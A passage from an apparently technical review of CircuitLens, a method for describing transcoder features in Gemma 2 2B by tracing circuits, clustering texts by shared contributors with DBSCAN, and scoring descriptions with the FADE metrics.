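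Ablation can miss tokens that matter. If a text mentions both a fox and a badger, either might be enough to activate the feature on "animal", so replacing one at a time would make both look unimportant, whereas attribution could credit both. Padding tokens also make the text unnatural, which may itself lower the activation. And a large fall after replacing "fox" shows that the word matters, but not how it influenced the activation on "animal". CircuitLens needs this information for clustering, since two texts can depend on similar words through different circuits.

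Attribution can pick out a few tokens from one run, and ablation can then test them. Neither method deals easily with absent words. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that the names of well-known people suppress. Such a feature may be active on a question about an unknown person partly because no familiar name suppresses it, and no token in the text accounts for that part of its activation.

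### What fixed attention leaves out

The token formula takes the attention weight as given, so it shows what a head carried from "fox" to "animal" but not why the head attended to "fox". For this feature, the reason may be the most interesting part, because something in the model must match "animal" to the earlier word for an animal. The formula includes the effect of that match only through the attention weight of 0.60.

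Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Ameisen and colleagues say it made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. In one of their examples, which resembles the "Aunt Sally" text described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the second "Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the word mattered because it followed "Aunt".

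Masking would inherit the omission. For a feature that fires on the second "Aunt" and promotes "Sally", the explainer might receive:

```
[...] Sally [...] <<<Aunt>>>
```

Masking removes the first "Aunt", which is the evidence that the feature continues a repeated phrase. Without it, the explainer could reasonably describe the feature as being about relatives. Token ablation would probably do better here, because replacing the first "Aunt" would change where the heads attend.

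Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) responded to the problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query, computed from the residual stream at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token. This gives a raw score for each earlier token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If sparse autoencoder features describe the stream at both tokens, the raw score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

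$$r[t]^{\top}W_{QK}\,r[s]=\sum_{m}\sum_{n}a_m[t]\,a_n[s]\,\bigl(v_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_n\bigr)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Feature $m$ is active at the current token $t$, with activation $a_m[t]$ and decoder vector $v_m$, and feature $n$ is active at the earlier token $s$, with activation $a_n[s]$ and decoder vector $v_n$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. A large term means this pair of features drew the head's attention to the earlier token. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

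In the Aunt Sally text, the heads that carried "Sally" forward responded partly to names in general and partly to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from only the part of the heads that determines attention. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This is strong evidence because the intervention changed where the heads attended without directly changing what they could copy.

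The experiment also shows that freezing attention patterns can be misleading. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. An attribution method with frozen attention leaves out that compensation, so it can overstate how much a single head matters.

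In another case, the attention heads matter more than the earlier words. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". Both answers depend on information from "banana", but the features at that token do not explain why the answers differ. They differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" and carries the information when the colour fits, and another set does so when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Masked text could show "banana" and the colour in both cases without revealing that the answer depends on whether they match. However, CircuitLens records the head along with the token, so its clustering might separate the two cases even if the snippets look alike.

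QK attributions do not yet fully explain attention. They account for the raw score at one earlier token, but the final weight also depends on the scores at all the others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important negative effects by hand. Many models, including the Gemma models that CircuitLens studies, also use rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on distance in a way that features in the residual stream do not capture. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to such models. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (February 2026) wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacked tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication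 in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend where it does.

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, comes closest to one CircuitLens could use for masking, because it scores every input token. It runs the original model once, then traces credit backwards layer by layer until all of it reaches the input tokens, which would help with the comma problem. Some versions follow only the keys, while others divide the credit among keys, queries and values. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". The correct name received the most credit in 97 of them.

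A method that only detected copying could do that too. The result for "Bob" is more informative. His second appearance indicates that he is the giver and so not the answer. The first "Bob" kept strong credit for promoting its own name, while the second lost it. This did not happen in control sentences with three different names, so the scores seem to reflect how the model detects the repetition. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

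The versions that follow all three routes give each a third of the credit by convention, and a different split could change which tokens pass a threshold. UNPACK traces credit from a predicted word, so CircuitLens would have to adapt it to start from a feature's encoder vector.

Another option is to replace the attention layers with interpretable features, as transcoders do for MLP layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features from the OpenMOSS group.

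## Grouping a feature's inputs by shared circuits

CircuitLens reuses its attributions to group a feature's texts by circuit. Golimblevskaia and colleagues prefer this to grouping the texts by meaning, which ignores the mechanism behind each activation.

### Choosing 100 activations

Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the usual focus on the strongest activations is sensible for neurons, whose activations are often noisy. But transcoders are designed to give each feature one meaning, so the researchers want to examine a feature's full range of activations. As with polysemantic neurons, this can also reveal meanings that the strongest activations miss.

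A plain random sample would consist almost entirely of weak activations, because most activations are close to zero. CircuitLens therefore divides the activations into 20 bins and gives each activation $i$ in bin $b$ a weight that depends on $n_b$, the number of activations in the bin:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}}$$

It then draws 100 activations without replacement, with probabilities proportional to these weights. Suppose one bin contains 10,000 weak activations and another contains 10 strong ones. Each strong activation has a weight of 0.126 and each weak one 0.00025, so a given strong activation is about 500 times as likely to be picked on the first draw. A bin's total weight is $n_b^{0.1}$, which is 2.5 for the weak bin and 1.3 for the strong one, so the weak bin has a thousand times as many activations but only about twice the total weight. Weighting each activation by $1/n_b$ would give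 every bin the same total weight, and weighting all activations equally would give a plain random sample.

The paper calls these quantile bins, which normally contain equal numbers of items. Every activation would then have the same weight, and the scheme would have no effect. For it to work as intended, the bins must hold different numbers of items, for example by covering equal ranges of activation strength.

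The texts come from a 24-million-token sample of the Pile, a large public text collection. Golimblevskaia and colleagues split the sample into single sentences, then removed duplicates and the shortest and longest 5%. Using single sentences limits what the method can find. If the violin in the earlier example had been in one sentence and "the case" in the next, the second sentence would not have activated the feature by itself, so it could not have entered the feature's sample of inputs.

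### Listing the contributors

For each of the 100 texts, CircuitLens lists the significant contributors to the activation. It identifies earlier features by layer and number, and it records each contribution from an attention head as a triple $(l, h, \Delta)$, where $l$ is the head's layer, $h$ is its number within that layer, and $\Delta$ is the position of the token it read from, relative to the activating token.

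In the fox sentence, "fox" comes 13 tokens before "animal", and "the" comes one token before "animal". Their entries are (3, 5, 13) and (2, 1, 1), where the last number is this distance. The triples leave out the words themselves because a head that fetches "piano" for "instrument" is doing the same job as when it fetches "fox" for "animal".

Including the distance is more questionable. If "piano" comes 9 tokens before "instrument", its entry is (3, 5, 9), and CircuitLens treats this as a completely different contributor from (3, 5, 13) in another text. Sharing the head that matters most therefore doesn't make the two texts count as more similar. Distance is useful information for a fixed phrase like "cup of", but for a reference to an earlier noun it mostly depends on how the sentence happens to be worded.

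The next step is a frequency filter. It keeps a contributor $f$ only if it appears in at least a fraction $\rho$ of the $N$ texts:

$$\frac{|\{j: f\in S_j\}|}{N}\ge\rho$$

Here $S_j$ is the contributor set of text $j$. The filter removes contributors that matter only in isolated texts, which makes the sets smaller and faster to compare.

The filter can also make the distance problem worse. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05, so a triple must appear in at least five of the 100 texts to be kept. If head 5 in layer 3 carries the earlier noun in 60 texts, at 20 different distances with three texts each, the filter removes all 20 triples, even though the head contributed in more than half the sample. Recording only the layer and head, or a rough range of distances, would avoid this.

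Rare meanings have a similar problem. If a second meaning accounts for four of the 100 texts, the filter removes every contributor that only those four share. The four texts keep only the contributors they share with other texts, so they may well end up in a larger group.

### How much overlap makes two texts neighbours

CircuitLens compares every pair of texts by the Jaccard similarity of their contributor sets, which is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either set:

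$$J(A,B)=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}$$

The clustering algorithm needs a distance, which is $1-J$. It treats two texts as neighbours if their distance is no greater than a setting called eps. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use 0.7 and also show one feature at 0.8. For texts with five contributors each, the arithmetic is:

| Shared contributors | Contributors in either set | Similarity | Distance | Neighbours at 0.7? | Neighbours at 0.8? |
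|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.57 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.89 | No | No |

An eps of 0.7 requires two sets of five contributors to share at least three, and an eps of 0.8 requires them to share at least two. For two sets of any equal size, the shared part must be at least 46% of each set at 0.7 and 33% at 0.8.

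Two texts can also be far apart because one has many more contributors than the other. If one text has three contributors and another has those three plus nine more, their similarity is 3/12 and their distance is 0.75, so they are not neighbours at a distance threshold of 0.7.

### From neighbours to clusters

According to the paper's main text, the clustering algorithm is DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise). Besides eps, it has a setting called min_samples. A text is a "core" text if at least min_samples texts, including itself, lie within eps of it. CircuitLens sets min_samples to 3, so a core text needs at least two other texts within eps.

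DBSCAN starts a cluster from a core text and adds all its neighbours. If any of these are core texts, it adds their neighbours too, and continues until it finds no more. Any text that is not a neighbour of a core text becomes an outlier. The number of clusters depends heavily on eps.

As scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.DBSCAN*, the reference page for a widely used Python implementation, points out, eps does not limit how far apart two members of a cluster can be. Here are four invented texts, with letters for their contributors:

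| Text | Contributors | Neighbours at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | 2 |
| 2 | c, d, e, f, g | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | e, f, g, h, i | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | g, h, i, j, k | 3 |

Texts 2 and 3 are core texts, so DBSCAN puts all four texts in one cluster, even though texts 1 and 4 have no contributors in common. This is called chaining. The documentation of hdbscan, another Python library, illustrates it with a map of a ride service's pick-up and drop-off points, where raising eps produces chains of clusters along the streets.

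Chaining could lead CircuitLens to describe texts with quite different circuits as one group, which clustering is supposed to prevent. Chaining is not always wrong, since a circuit might vary gradually from text to text. Reporting the largest distance within each cluster would at least show where chaining happens.

There is also some doubt about which algorithm produced the published clusters. The paper's appendix names HDBSCAN instead, with "eps = 0.7" and "min_samples = 3". According to scikit-learn's documentation, HDBSCAN runs DBSCAN over varying values of eps and looks for the most stable clustering across them, so it doesn't need an eps. Its optional cluster_selection_epsilon setting merges clusters below a chosen distance.

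If the appendix means this setting, a value of 0.7 would prevent very fine splits but still allow looser clusters. Two texts at a distance of 0.75 could then share a cluster without a chain of closer texts between them. By default, scikit-learn's HDBSCAN also treats groups of fewer than five texts as outliers, whereas DBSCAN with min_samples at 3 accepts a cluster of three.

The name "eps" suggests ordinary DBSCAN, because scikit-learn's DBSCAN has a parameter with that name. Anyone reproducing the cluster counts would need to know for certain which algorithm was used.

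### From clusters to a description

The explainer model, GPT-4o-mini, writes one sentence about each cluster. It then receives a second prompt with instructions to combine these descriptions into a single sentence of under 30 words, looking for what they have in common and merging any that overlap. It may name several main concepts if there are several.

Merging the descriptions can undo some of the benefit of clustering. If a feature has five unrelated clusters, the merged description has room for about six words on each. The less the clusters have in common, the more likely the description is to be vague. PRISM, a method that groups texts by meaning, keeps a separate description for each group. CircuitLens also produces separate descriptions before merging them, and these are probably more useful to someone studying a particular feature.

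### What the number of clusters means

Golimblevskaia and colleagues counted clusters for features in four layers of Gemma 2 2B. The table also gives the average number of features active at each token in those layers' transcoders, which matters for interpreting the counts.

| Layer | Average clusters per feature | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 76 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 70 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 6 |
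| 21 | 2.95 | 13 |

They attribute the low count in layer 0 to its lack of circuit structure. Its features mostly respond to particular tokens regardless of context. They see clear polysemanticity in layer 7, which has the fewest features with a single cluster. Many features in layer 12 have either one cluster or a large number, and the layer also has the largest share of features whose texts are all outliers. They suggest that features in layer 21, which is closer to the output, take part in several circuits to support different outputs.

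The layer 0 figure is weak evidence about polysemanticity. There are no earlier features to serve as contributors, so a feature's contributor set can include almost nothing except layer 0 attention heads. As the paper defines it, the set also has no entry for a token's own vector. Suppose a layer 0 feature responds to both "violin" and "parcel" because their token vectors both line up with its encoder vector. The two words could produce identical contributor sets and end up in one cluster, even though the feature has two meanings.

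The average of 1.05 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that layer 0 features have "few or no clusters beyond outliers". It would make more sense if the count included the outliers as a cluster. This could easily happen because scikit-learn gives outliers their own label, −1. In that case, the counts for the other layers would be too high too.

The high cluster count in layer 7 may be partly due to the transcoder. About 70 of its features are active at each token, compared with 6 in layer 12. The two transcoders are the same size, so the average layer 7 feature is active about twelve times as often. Its 100 sampled texts are therefore likely to be more varied, regardless of what the language model computes in that layer. A sparser transcoder for layer 7 might give a lower count. But sparsity cannot fully explain the differences between layers, because layer 0 has even more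 active features and the fewest clusters.

A feature with four clusters may be polysemantic, but it may also respond to one thing that the model detects through four different circuits. A feature for references to earlier nouns, for instance, might have one circuit for "the animal" and another for "the latter". Both circuits would serve the same purpose, so calling the feature polysemantic would be misleading.

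A third possibility is that eps is too small. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that an eps of 0.7 often splits a feature with a single meaning into narrower concepts. For example, one colour feature has two clusters and several outliers at 0.7 but only one cluster at 0.8. They leave tuning these settings to future work. Until the settings are tuned, the averages are better for comparing features within a layer than for estimating how many meanings a feature has.

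The sample size also affects which meanings the clustering finds. If a meaning accounts for 2% of the weighted activations, the chance that at least three of the 100 sampled texts have it is only about one in three. DBSCAN usually cannot form a cluster from fewer than three. A larger sample would find more of the rare meanings, but it would also include more intermediate texts, which could merge separate clusters.

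Researchers could get a baseline by shuffling the contributors among the texts while keeping each set's size and each contributor's frequency the same. Any clusters the algorithm then found would be due to chance. If layer 7 features still averaged four clusters, the figure of 4.5 would mean very little.

### Contributors near the cutoff

Jaccard similarity depends only on which contributors are in each set and ignores how much each one contributed. Suppose that in each of two texts, one contributor supplies 80% of the activation and four others supply 5% each. If the texts share only the four small contributors, their distance is 0.33 and they are neighbours. If they share only the large one, their distance is 0.89 and they are not neighbours. For most purposes, sharing the large contributor should make the texts closer than sharing the four small ones.

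A weighted version of the measure would fix the example:

$$J_w(A,B)=\frac{\sum_k \min(a_k,b_k)}{\sum_k \max(a_k,b_k)}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the contributions of contributor $k$ in the two texts. The first pair now has a distance of 0.89 and the second pair 0.33. PURE also accounts for size, because it clusters the attributions themselves.

Contributors that are nearly always present cause a different problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that L6F2267 (feature 2267 in layer 6), L7F3099 and L8F3099 appear in the circuits for most of the inputs they examined. These features are active on a great many texts and are hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the features may compensate for the transcoder's imperfect reconstruction of the MLP layer.

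The frequency filter has no upper limit, so these features stay in the sets. If two texts have five contributors each and share three of these features, the distance between them is at most 0.57. That makes them neighbours at the 0.7 cutoff even if they share no other contributors. With ten contributors each, the same three features would leave a distance of up to 0.82, which is above the cutoff. An upper limit on frequency, or a lower weight for common contributors, would make the clusters depend more on what distinguishes the texts.

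The cutoff for including a contributor in a text's set can also separate texts that have almost the same circuit. Suppose the same seven contributors have nearly equal scores in two texts, with two well above the cutoff and five very close to it. If three of the five pass in the first text and the other two pass in the second, the sets share only two of the seven contributors. The distance between them is then 0.71, so the texts don't count as neighbours when the limit is 0.7.

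How often this happens in CircuitLens depends on how many contributors lie close to the cutoff. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied a related cutoff and found that small changes move features across it all the time. Li used small Pythia language models and mainly TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. In the most closely studied pair, the SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token and set the rest to zero.

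Li set one active feature in an SAE to zero and checked whether the next layer's SAE selected different features. Across five pairs of public SAEs, the selection changed in 74 to 89% of cases. Even reducing one feature by 10% changed it in 19 to 25% of cases. When zeroing a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the total change in the next layer's features, measured by squared size.

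Two other SAEs keep every feature with a positive score, so a feature that becomes active starts just above zero. Zeroing one feature in these SAEs still turned some other feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the change. In a TopK SAE, by contrast, a newly selected feature jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. Adding an entry to a contributor set causes a similar jump, because an entry that barely qualifies counts as much as any other.

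Li also showed that this affects attribution graphs. A standard graph predicts how an intervention changes the features that were already active but omits features that enter the selection. In one pair of SAEs, its median error was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Updating every feature's score and reapplying the selection rule reduced the error to 0.121.

But predicting the features more accurately made the predictions of the model's output worse. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, measuring the change in the model's preference for the correct verb. The average error was 0.285 with the updated selection, 0.146 with the original one, and 0.237 when predicting no change. The features that entered the selection accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the output.

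This happens because swapping features near the cutoff changes the SAE's reconstruction more than it changes the model's internal state. The part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. If the same is true of transcoders, the contributors most likely to differ between two similar texts may often be those that affect the model least.

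Li compared SAEs trained from different random starts and also found that much of the apparent disagreement between their attribution graphs came from features that had only just missed the selection cutoff. Li could reconstruct 85% of an attribution graph by expressing one SAE's features as combinations of another's, but 47% when the second graph included only its own selected features. Adding back the tenth of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of this loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

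These results show that a list of active features can change a great deal when the model's behaviour changes little, which is a good reason to test the clusters in CircuitLens directly. They do not show that those clusters are unstable, because Li's cutoff determines which features are active, whereas CircuitLens applies a further cutoff to their contributions. The transcoders for Gemma also use a separate threshold for each feature instead of keeping a fixed number of active features.

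One could test the clusters by rerunning CircuitLens with slightly different cutoffs and counting how many pairs of texts stay in the same cluster. A more demanding test would use a transcoder trained from a different random initialization. The contributing features would then differ, but most of the same texts should still cluster together if the clusters reflect how the language model works.

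## What masked clusters revealed in four Gemma features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues illustrate CircuitLens with several features from Gemma 2 2B. For four of them, the paper gives enough detail to see which step produced the explanation, and the step varies by feature.

### L12F619: references to something already mentioned

The paper shows three clusters of texts for L12F619. Within each cluster, the words the feature fires on have something in common, but no pattern covers all three clusters. An explainer model that saw only those words would probably list a few unrelated topics.

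In the masked texts, the tokens that contributed through attention heads are either earlier mentions of something or words that refer back to it, such as "the", "this", "that", "former" or "latter". The feature seems to fire when a sentence returns to something it has already introduced. L4F13598, the feature behind the fox example, is eight layers earlier and has much the same description.

The pattern runs through all three clusters, so masking revealed it without any need for clustering. Clustering may even have obscured it, since the explainer might report three topics instead of one grammatical pattern. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say clustering can pick up sub-circuits as well as main circuits, which could explain the split. The distances recorded in the contributor sets could be another reason.

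The repeated appearance of "the" is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the most common word in English and usually comes shortly before a noun, so it would appear in many snippets even if CircuitLens kept tokens at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns about this kind of result, since attribution methods and sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A simple control would be to keep the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each text and see whether readers still find the pattern. They would probably still find "the" but rarely an earlier word that matches the active one in meaning, so those matches are the better evidence.

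The description is also too broad. The layer 12 transcoder has about 16,000 features, and about 6 are active at each token, so the average feature fires once in roughly 2,700 tokens. English prose refers back to something every sentence or two. Unless L12F619 fires far more often than most features in its layer, it must stay inactive on nearly all of these references, and the description leaves out what distinguishes the ones that activate it.

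One way to check a feature's description is to generate new texts that fit it and see whether the feature fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) did this for SAE features and found eight with interpretability scores above 0.9 but zero sensitivity on the new texts. For three of the eight, the texts may explain the zero sensitivity, because they began with the words meant to activate the feature.

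Comparing L12F619 with L4F13598 on the same texts might also help. Kim and colleagues describe an SAE feature that fires only on "state" and a similar one that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford". The first looks sensible on its own, but the second seems to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", so the boundary between them is arbitrary. The two Gemma features may divide up references in an equally odd way, which nobody would notice by reading only one of them.

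### L21F612: anatomy, dashes and abbreviations

Clustering is more useful for L21F612. In texts about anatomy, this feature often fires on "and", "our", "in" and "the", so the highlighted words don't show what the text is about.

CircuitLens found three clusters, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues name some of the upstream features in each:

| Cluster | Upstream features |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | L6F2348 (arms and other body parts), L18F11844 (joints and bone disease), L19F4553 (medical procedures on particular body parts of animals), L11F3544 (medicine in general), L10F16169 ("our") |
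| Dashes | L0F1168 (the dash itself), L6F6265 (tokens after a dash), L5F6988 (expressions such as "first-in-first-out") |
| Medical texts with abbreviations | Many medical features, L10F2796 (abbreviations), L0F2514 and L5F14644 ("@" or "at") |

The output analysis explains the odd choice of words in the anatomy cluster. In this cluster, the feature consistently helps produce the names of body parts, which can follow words like "in" and "our". After "flexion in", for instance, the model outputs "knee". Masking the input could not have shown this by itself, because no body part appears in the input yet.

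The split between anatomy and dashes is convincing because the features named for the two clusters have nothing obvious in common. The split between the two medical clusters is less convincing. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the medical context drives the third cluster more than any particular word does, and they found no feature devoted solely to "@" or "at". If they are right, the anatomy and abbreviation clusters may share one medical circuit, which the algorithm divided because of incidental words.

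It is also unclear whether the three clusters correspond to three functions. L21F612 has one decoder vector, so it adds the same direction to the residual stream after a dash as after "flexion in". It should therefore directly favour much the same next words in every cluster. If those words are body parts, the dash cluster might contain places where a body part could follow a dash, or activations that serve no purpose.

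Later layers can still turn the same addition into different outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, 2026) removed individual SAE features in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed in each. Few features had a consistent effect in a single direction. Effects were more structured for features tied to fixed information, such as facts, and mostly diffuse for features tied to operations that depend on the context. The paper studied SAE features rather than transcoder features, but the same experiment on L21F612 would show whether the clusters differ in their effects as well as their causes.

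The labels in the table need some caution too. L10F16169 is called the "our" feature because it fires on "our", but L21F612 also fires on "our", and that turned out to be a poor description of it. Labels for upstream features that are based only on the words they fire on could be poor descriptions for the same reason.

### L21F91: "on the basis of"

L21F91 fires on "on" and on certain verbs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give four examples, in which the model continued the text from the word where the feature fired:

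| Subject of the text | Feature fires on | Other input words kept | Output words the feature helped produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future research | on | work, conducted | the basis |
| Stars in a cluster | on | none | the basis of |
| Targets of a sky survey | identified | targets, were | from |
| A tunnelling mechanism | proposed | mechanism, is | based on |

Judging by the input alone, this feature seems to respond to scientific prose, or perhaps to verbs that report what researchers did. The output words are much more informative, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that the feature mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". That finding came from scoring the feature's contribution to the words the model wrote next, not from masking the input or clustering.

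The survey example doesn't quite fit. The model continued with "using the 2MASS survey" and then began a new sentence saying that the targets "were selected from" something. The feature contributed to "from" but apparently not to "using". All four examples fit a broader description, that the feature helps to introduce the source or grounds of something, though four texts are limited evidence for it.

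The survey and tunnelling examples also show why it is useful to check later tokens. "From" comes at least ten tokens after the activation, and "based" at least four. If the researchers had scored only the first new token, they would have found "the" twice and nothing in the other two texts.

L21F91 contributes to "basis", but the model might have written the word without it. "The basis of" is a plausible guess after "conducted on", and other features probably push towards it too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that changing one transcoder feature rarely changes the output much, because similar concepts are spread over many features and layers. Switching off L21F91 at "on" and letting the model continue would show whether it still writes the phrase.

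### The colour feature: several clusters or one

The last feature fires on colour words and sometimes on materials, most strongly when they describe clothes. Activations alone were enough to describe it. Neuronpedia's description was "words describing colors or materials". MaxAct*, a baseline method that shows an explainer 15 texts sampled from the 1,000 strongest activations, gave "description of colors associated with clothing and objects". The CircuitLens description adds very little to these, as it lists some colours and mentions clothing and materials.

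With eps at 0.7, the clustering divided the texts like this:

| Group | Coloured things in the texts |
|---|---|
| White clothes | dress, lab coat, robe |
| Coloured containers | black plastic bag, green box |
| Outliers | blue frock, white flowers, grey mouse |

Separating a blue frock from a white dress does not help in understanding the feature. With eps at 0.8, all these texts form one cluster, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues agree is clearer. They say that all the texts share circuits with features for materials (L2F2256) and colours (nine features, from L0F8416 to L10F10449), along with the three dense features that appear in most circuits.

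Each text probably has only some of these 13 colour features in its contributor set. If every text had all 13, two sets of equal size would need at least 29 contributors each to have a Jaccard distance above 0.7, but the paper says that each input has only a few contributors. Jaccard similarity treats a feature for white and a feature for green as completely different contributors, even though a person can see that both are about colour. This would explain why the algorithm split a feature that looks like a single concept to a reader.

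The explainer may also have named the container group after the wrong thing. When the feature fires on "green" in "a large green box", the model has not yet reached "box", so the noun cannot have caused the activation or put the text in this group. The snippets include the noun because they also show output words, which the feature presumably helped predict. The text about the bag does mention a bag earlier, but the other text mentions only a stereo speaker before the box. Both have "a large" just before the colour, which may be what their circuits share, although the masked snippets omit it. In that case, "containers" describes only the nouns that happened to come next.

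The choice of 0.8 came from reading the texts, so it isn't a rule for other features. In L21F612, the same setting might merge the anatomy and dash clusters, which it seems useful to keep separate. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest using evaluation scores to choose the settings in future work.

### Chosen examples and missing interventions

Golimblevskaia and colleagues chose these four features as illustrations and interpreted them by eye, so the cases give little idea of how often the method works. Dunefsky and colleagues ran a harder test. They picked nine features at random, including the citation feature described earlier, and studied them blind because they worried that a researcher who has already seen the texts may look only for circuits that confirm a first impression. They also ran a restricted version of the test, because layer 0 features mostly stand for single tokens and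 can reveal much of the prompt.

Suggested labels can influence a reader in a similar way. One of Kim and colleagues' experts saw the suggestion "missing" before reading a feature's texts, then searched the texts for that idea. The expert found few matches and marked the description as needing revision, but the suggestion had still determined what the expert looked for. Someone reading a cluster already labelled "white clothes" may likewise search its texts for white clothes.

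Even a correct reading of the texts may not reveal what a feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) compared two transcoder features that both fire on "green" and promote green-related words, in a preliminary report from Anthropic titled *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

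They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick the feature in each group whose suppression would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the top texts alone and 0.355 when it also saw the promoted words and the later features that each candidate connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, but the top texts clearly helped little. The colour feature in Gemma could be as specialised as the hex feature, and we couldn't tell from its list of colour-related inputs.

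Golimblevskaia and colleagues did not intervene on the upstream features they name. Neuronpedia gives a simple example of such an intervention with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The circuit appears to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the features for "Texas" changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing those for "capital" changed it to Texas. The proposed circuit predicts both results.

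For L21F612, the equivalent test would be to suppress the body-part and joint features (L6F2348 and L18F11844) in texts from both the anatomy and dash clusters, then do the same with the dash features. If each intervention reduced L21F612's activation mainly in its own cluster, the two clusters would reflect separate causes inside the model. If suppressing the body-part and joint features also reduced activation in the dash cluster, that cluster would probably be another part of the medical circuit.

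## Whether circuit-based descriptions are better

A few chosen features can't show whether tracing circuits usually gives better descriptions, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens descriptions of Gemma 2 2B's transcoder features with two sets of descriptions written from activations alone, scoring them on four measures. On a large dataset, CircuitLens scored much higher on one measure, somewhat higher on another, and about the same on the other two. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from using circuits.

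### The four scores

The scores come from *FADE* (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation; Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini by default, as a judge.

For clarity, the judge writes texts that fit the description. FADE runs these through the model being studied and compares the feature's activations with those on ordinary sentences:

$$\text{clarity}=\bigl|\,2\,P(a_c>a_n)-1\,\bigr|$$

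Here $a_c$ is the activation on a randomly chosen written text and $a_n$ the activation on a random ordinary sentence. The score is 1 if every written text activates the feature more strongly than every ordinary sentence, and 0 if there is no difference. (Ties have to count as half. The printed formula counts them as nothing, which would give a nearly perfect score to a description whose texts never activate a sparse feature.)

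For a feature that is inactive on nearly all sentences, clarity is roughly the share of written texts that activate it. If 60% of the written texts and 1% of ordinary sentences activate the feature, its clarity is about 0.59.

For responsiveness, the judge rates how well each of 500 real sentences fits the description, as 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) or 2 (clearly). FADE discards the sentences rated 1 and applies the clarity formula to the other two groups. A high score means that sentences fitting the description activate the feature more than sentences that don't.

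Purity uses the same ratings but measures how consistently the strongest activations fit the description. FADE ranks the sentences from strongest to weakest activation. For each sentence that fits, it computes the share of sentences up to and including that one that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If three of six sentences fit and they rank first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.6, and purity is 0.87. If they rank third, fourth and fifth, purity is 0.48. A low score usually means that the feature also responds to things the description leaves out.

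One SAE feature that Puri and colleagues examined responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because the judge wrote texts about belts, and most of them didn't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real sentences that activated the feature contained the word "belt". Clarity is therefore the score most likely to reveal that a description omits necessary context. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that overly broad descriptions reduce clarity, while overly narrow ones reduce responsiveness and purity because they miss real activating texts.

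The last score is steering faithfulness, which tests the feature's effect on the output. FADE takes 50 sentences and lets the model continue each one for 30 tokens while it changes the feature's activation. It does this with seven multipliers from −50 to 50. For sparse features, it multiplies the highest activation found in the data. The judge then decides which continuations express the described concept:

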